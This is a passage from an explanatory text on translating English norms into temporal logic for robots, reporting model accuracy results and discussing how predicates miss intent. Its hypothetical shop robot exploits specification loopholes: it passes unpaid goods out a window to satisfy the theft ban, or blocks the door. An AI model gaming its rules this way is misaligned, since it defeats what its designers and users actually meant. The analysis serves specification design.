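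### Translating English into formulas

If people find formulas difficult, a language model could write them. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, compared two large models with programs small enough to run on a robot. A translation counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula. The large models had one run each:

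| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Best small language model | Small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a mobile robot | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 66.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 83.6% | 95.4% |

For the robot and the rover, the classifier answers a fixed list of multiple-choice questions, such as whether the robot must avoid some place and which one. A program assembles the formula from the answers, so the classifier never generates text. The whole process takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Nested formulas don't fit a fixed list, so a second version builds them from the outermost operator inwards, which takes about 7.5 seconds. Schön and colleagues note that a translator's accuracy can't exceed the share of intended norms its language can express. In the mobile-robot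 test, the list covered 99.4 percent of the reference formulas, so the restriction lowered that limit only slightly.

All the translators did worst on the nested formulas, although the tests differ in other ways too. Even with the best result, a 0.972 probability of translating each norm correctly, a set of 20 norms has a 43 percent chance of containing at least one mistake if errors are independent. The classifier always produces a syntactically valid formula, so a robot would carry out a wrong one without any error message.

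In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six somewhat older models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 15 requirements from real software documents. The models' first-attempt success rates ranged from 63 to 83 percent. Of the 450 formulas, 32 left out part of the requirement, 29 had badly formed propositions, and 23 could be true even when the requirement was broken.

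The two hardest requirements both concerned permissions, which had also caused the trouble with the Privacy Act. One allows a manual override except under two special conditions, e and h, and only 17 percent of its translations were correct. A typical answer was G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p), where a means that automatic control is on and p that an override is permitted. This formula requires the permission in normal conditions but doesn't rule it out in the special ones. It also needs a ban such as G((e ∨ h) → X ¬p). The other requirement lets only the person who started a call talk, while everyone else may only listen, and 27 percent of its translations were correct.

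There is less evidence about branching-time logics such as CTL. Newcomb and Ochoa cite an earlier CTL system that reached 46.4 percent accuracy after special training, compared with 2 percent for a language model given only instructions and examples. Current models may do much better.

A user can also specify a norm without reading or writing formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program shows the user trajectories and asks whether each is acceptable. Each answer rules out the candidate formulas inconsistent with it. If each answer removed half of the candidates, 20 answers would reduce a million formulas to one. Judging one trajectory at a time suits people better than checking formulas. However, the demonstration used a simulated user who knew the right answers, and the program can find only norms that its predicates can express.

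### What the predicates leave out

A correct formula may still fail to capture what the designer meant. Suppose the shop has an open window and the user is waiting outside. A robot that passes unpaid goods to the user through the window has not broken the formula's ban on theft, because it is not holding the goods when it leaves.

Whether it has a reason to do so depends on the wording of its other norm. The next table, calculated from the definitions, compares the original fetching norm with one that only requires the user to receive the items:

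| What the robot does | Thefts | Missing if it must leave holding them | Missing if the user must receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys one item and brings it out | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes both out of the window | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Under the original norm, the robot buys one item. The second norm better describes what the user wants, but it makes the window the best choice.

None of the richer languages closes this gap by itself, because operators for time limits, "again and again" and "it remains possible" don't change what "holding" means. The designer could instead forbid unpaid goods from being outside the shop, whoever is holding them. But then the robot would violate the norm whenever another customer stole something, so it would have a reason to block the door. To exclude that case, the designer needs a predicate for goods that the robot removed, and has to decide whether leaving the door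 open for a thief counts as removing them. A robot could also swap two price tags and pay too little, and bought(o) would still be true.

Planners also rely on a labelling function, a program that determines which predicates are true in each state. Yang and colleagues describe it as a classifier, and on a physical robot it will make mistakes. Temporal operators can magnify the effect of these mistakes. If a detector raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of steps, a norm of the form G ¬p has a 63 percent chance of appearing broken within 1,000 steps.

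Such an error can change how the robot behaves afterwards. If the robot wrongly detects that it has bumped into someone, the norm ⟨p⟩.G ¬bump(p) gives it no further reason to avoid that person, because each person can count as only one violation. With an F norm, one false reading can instead satisfy the norm, so a robot that wrongly detects that it is outside with the watch will treat its errand as complete and may go home without the watch.
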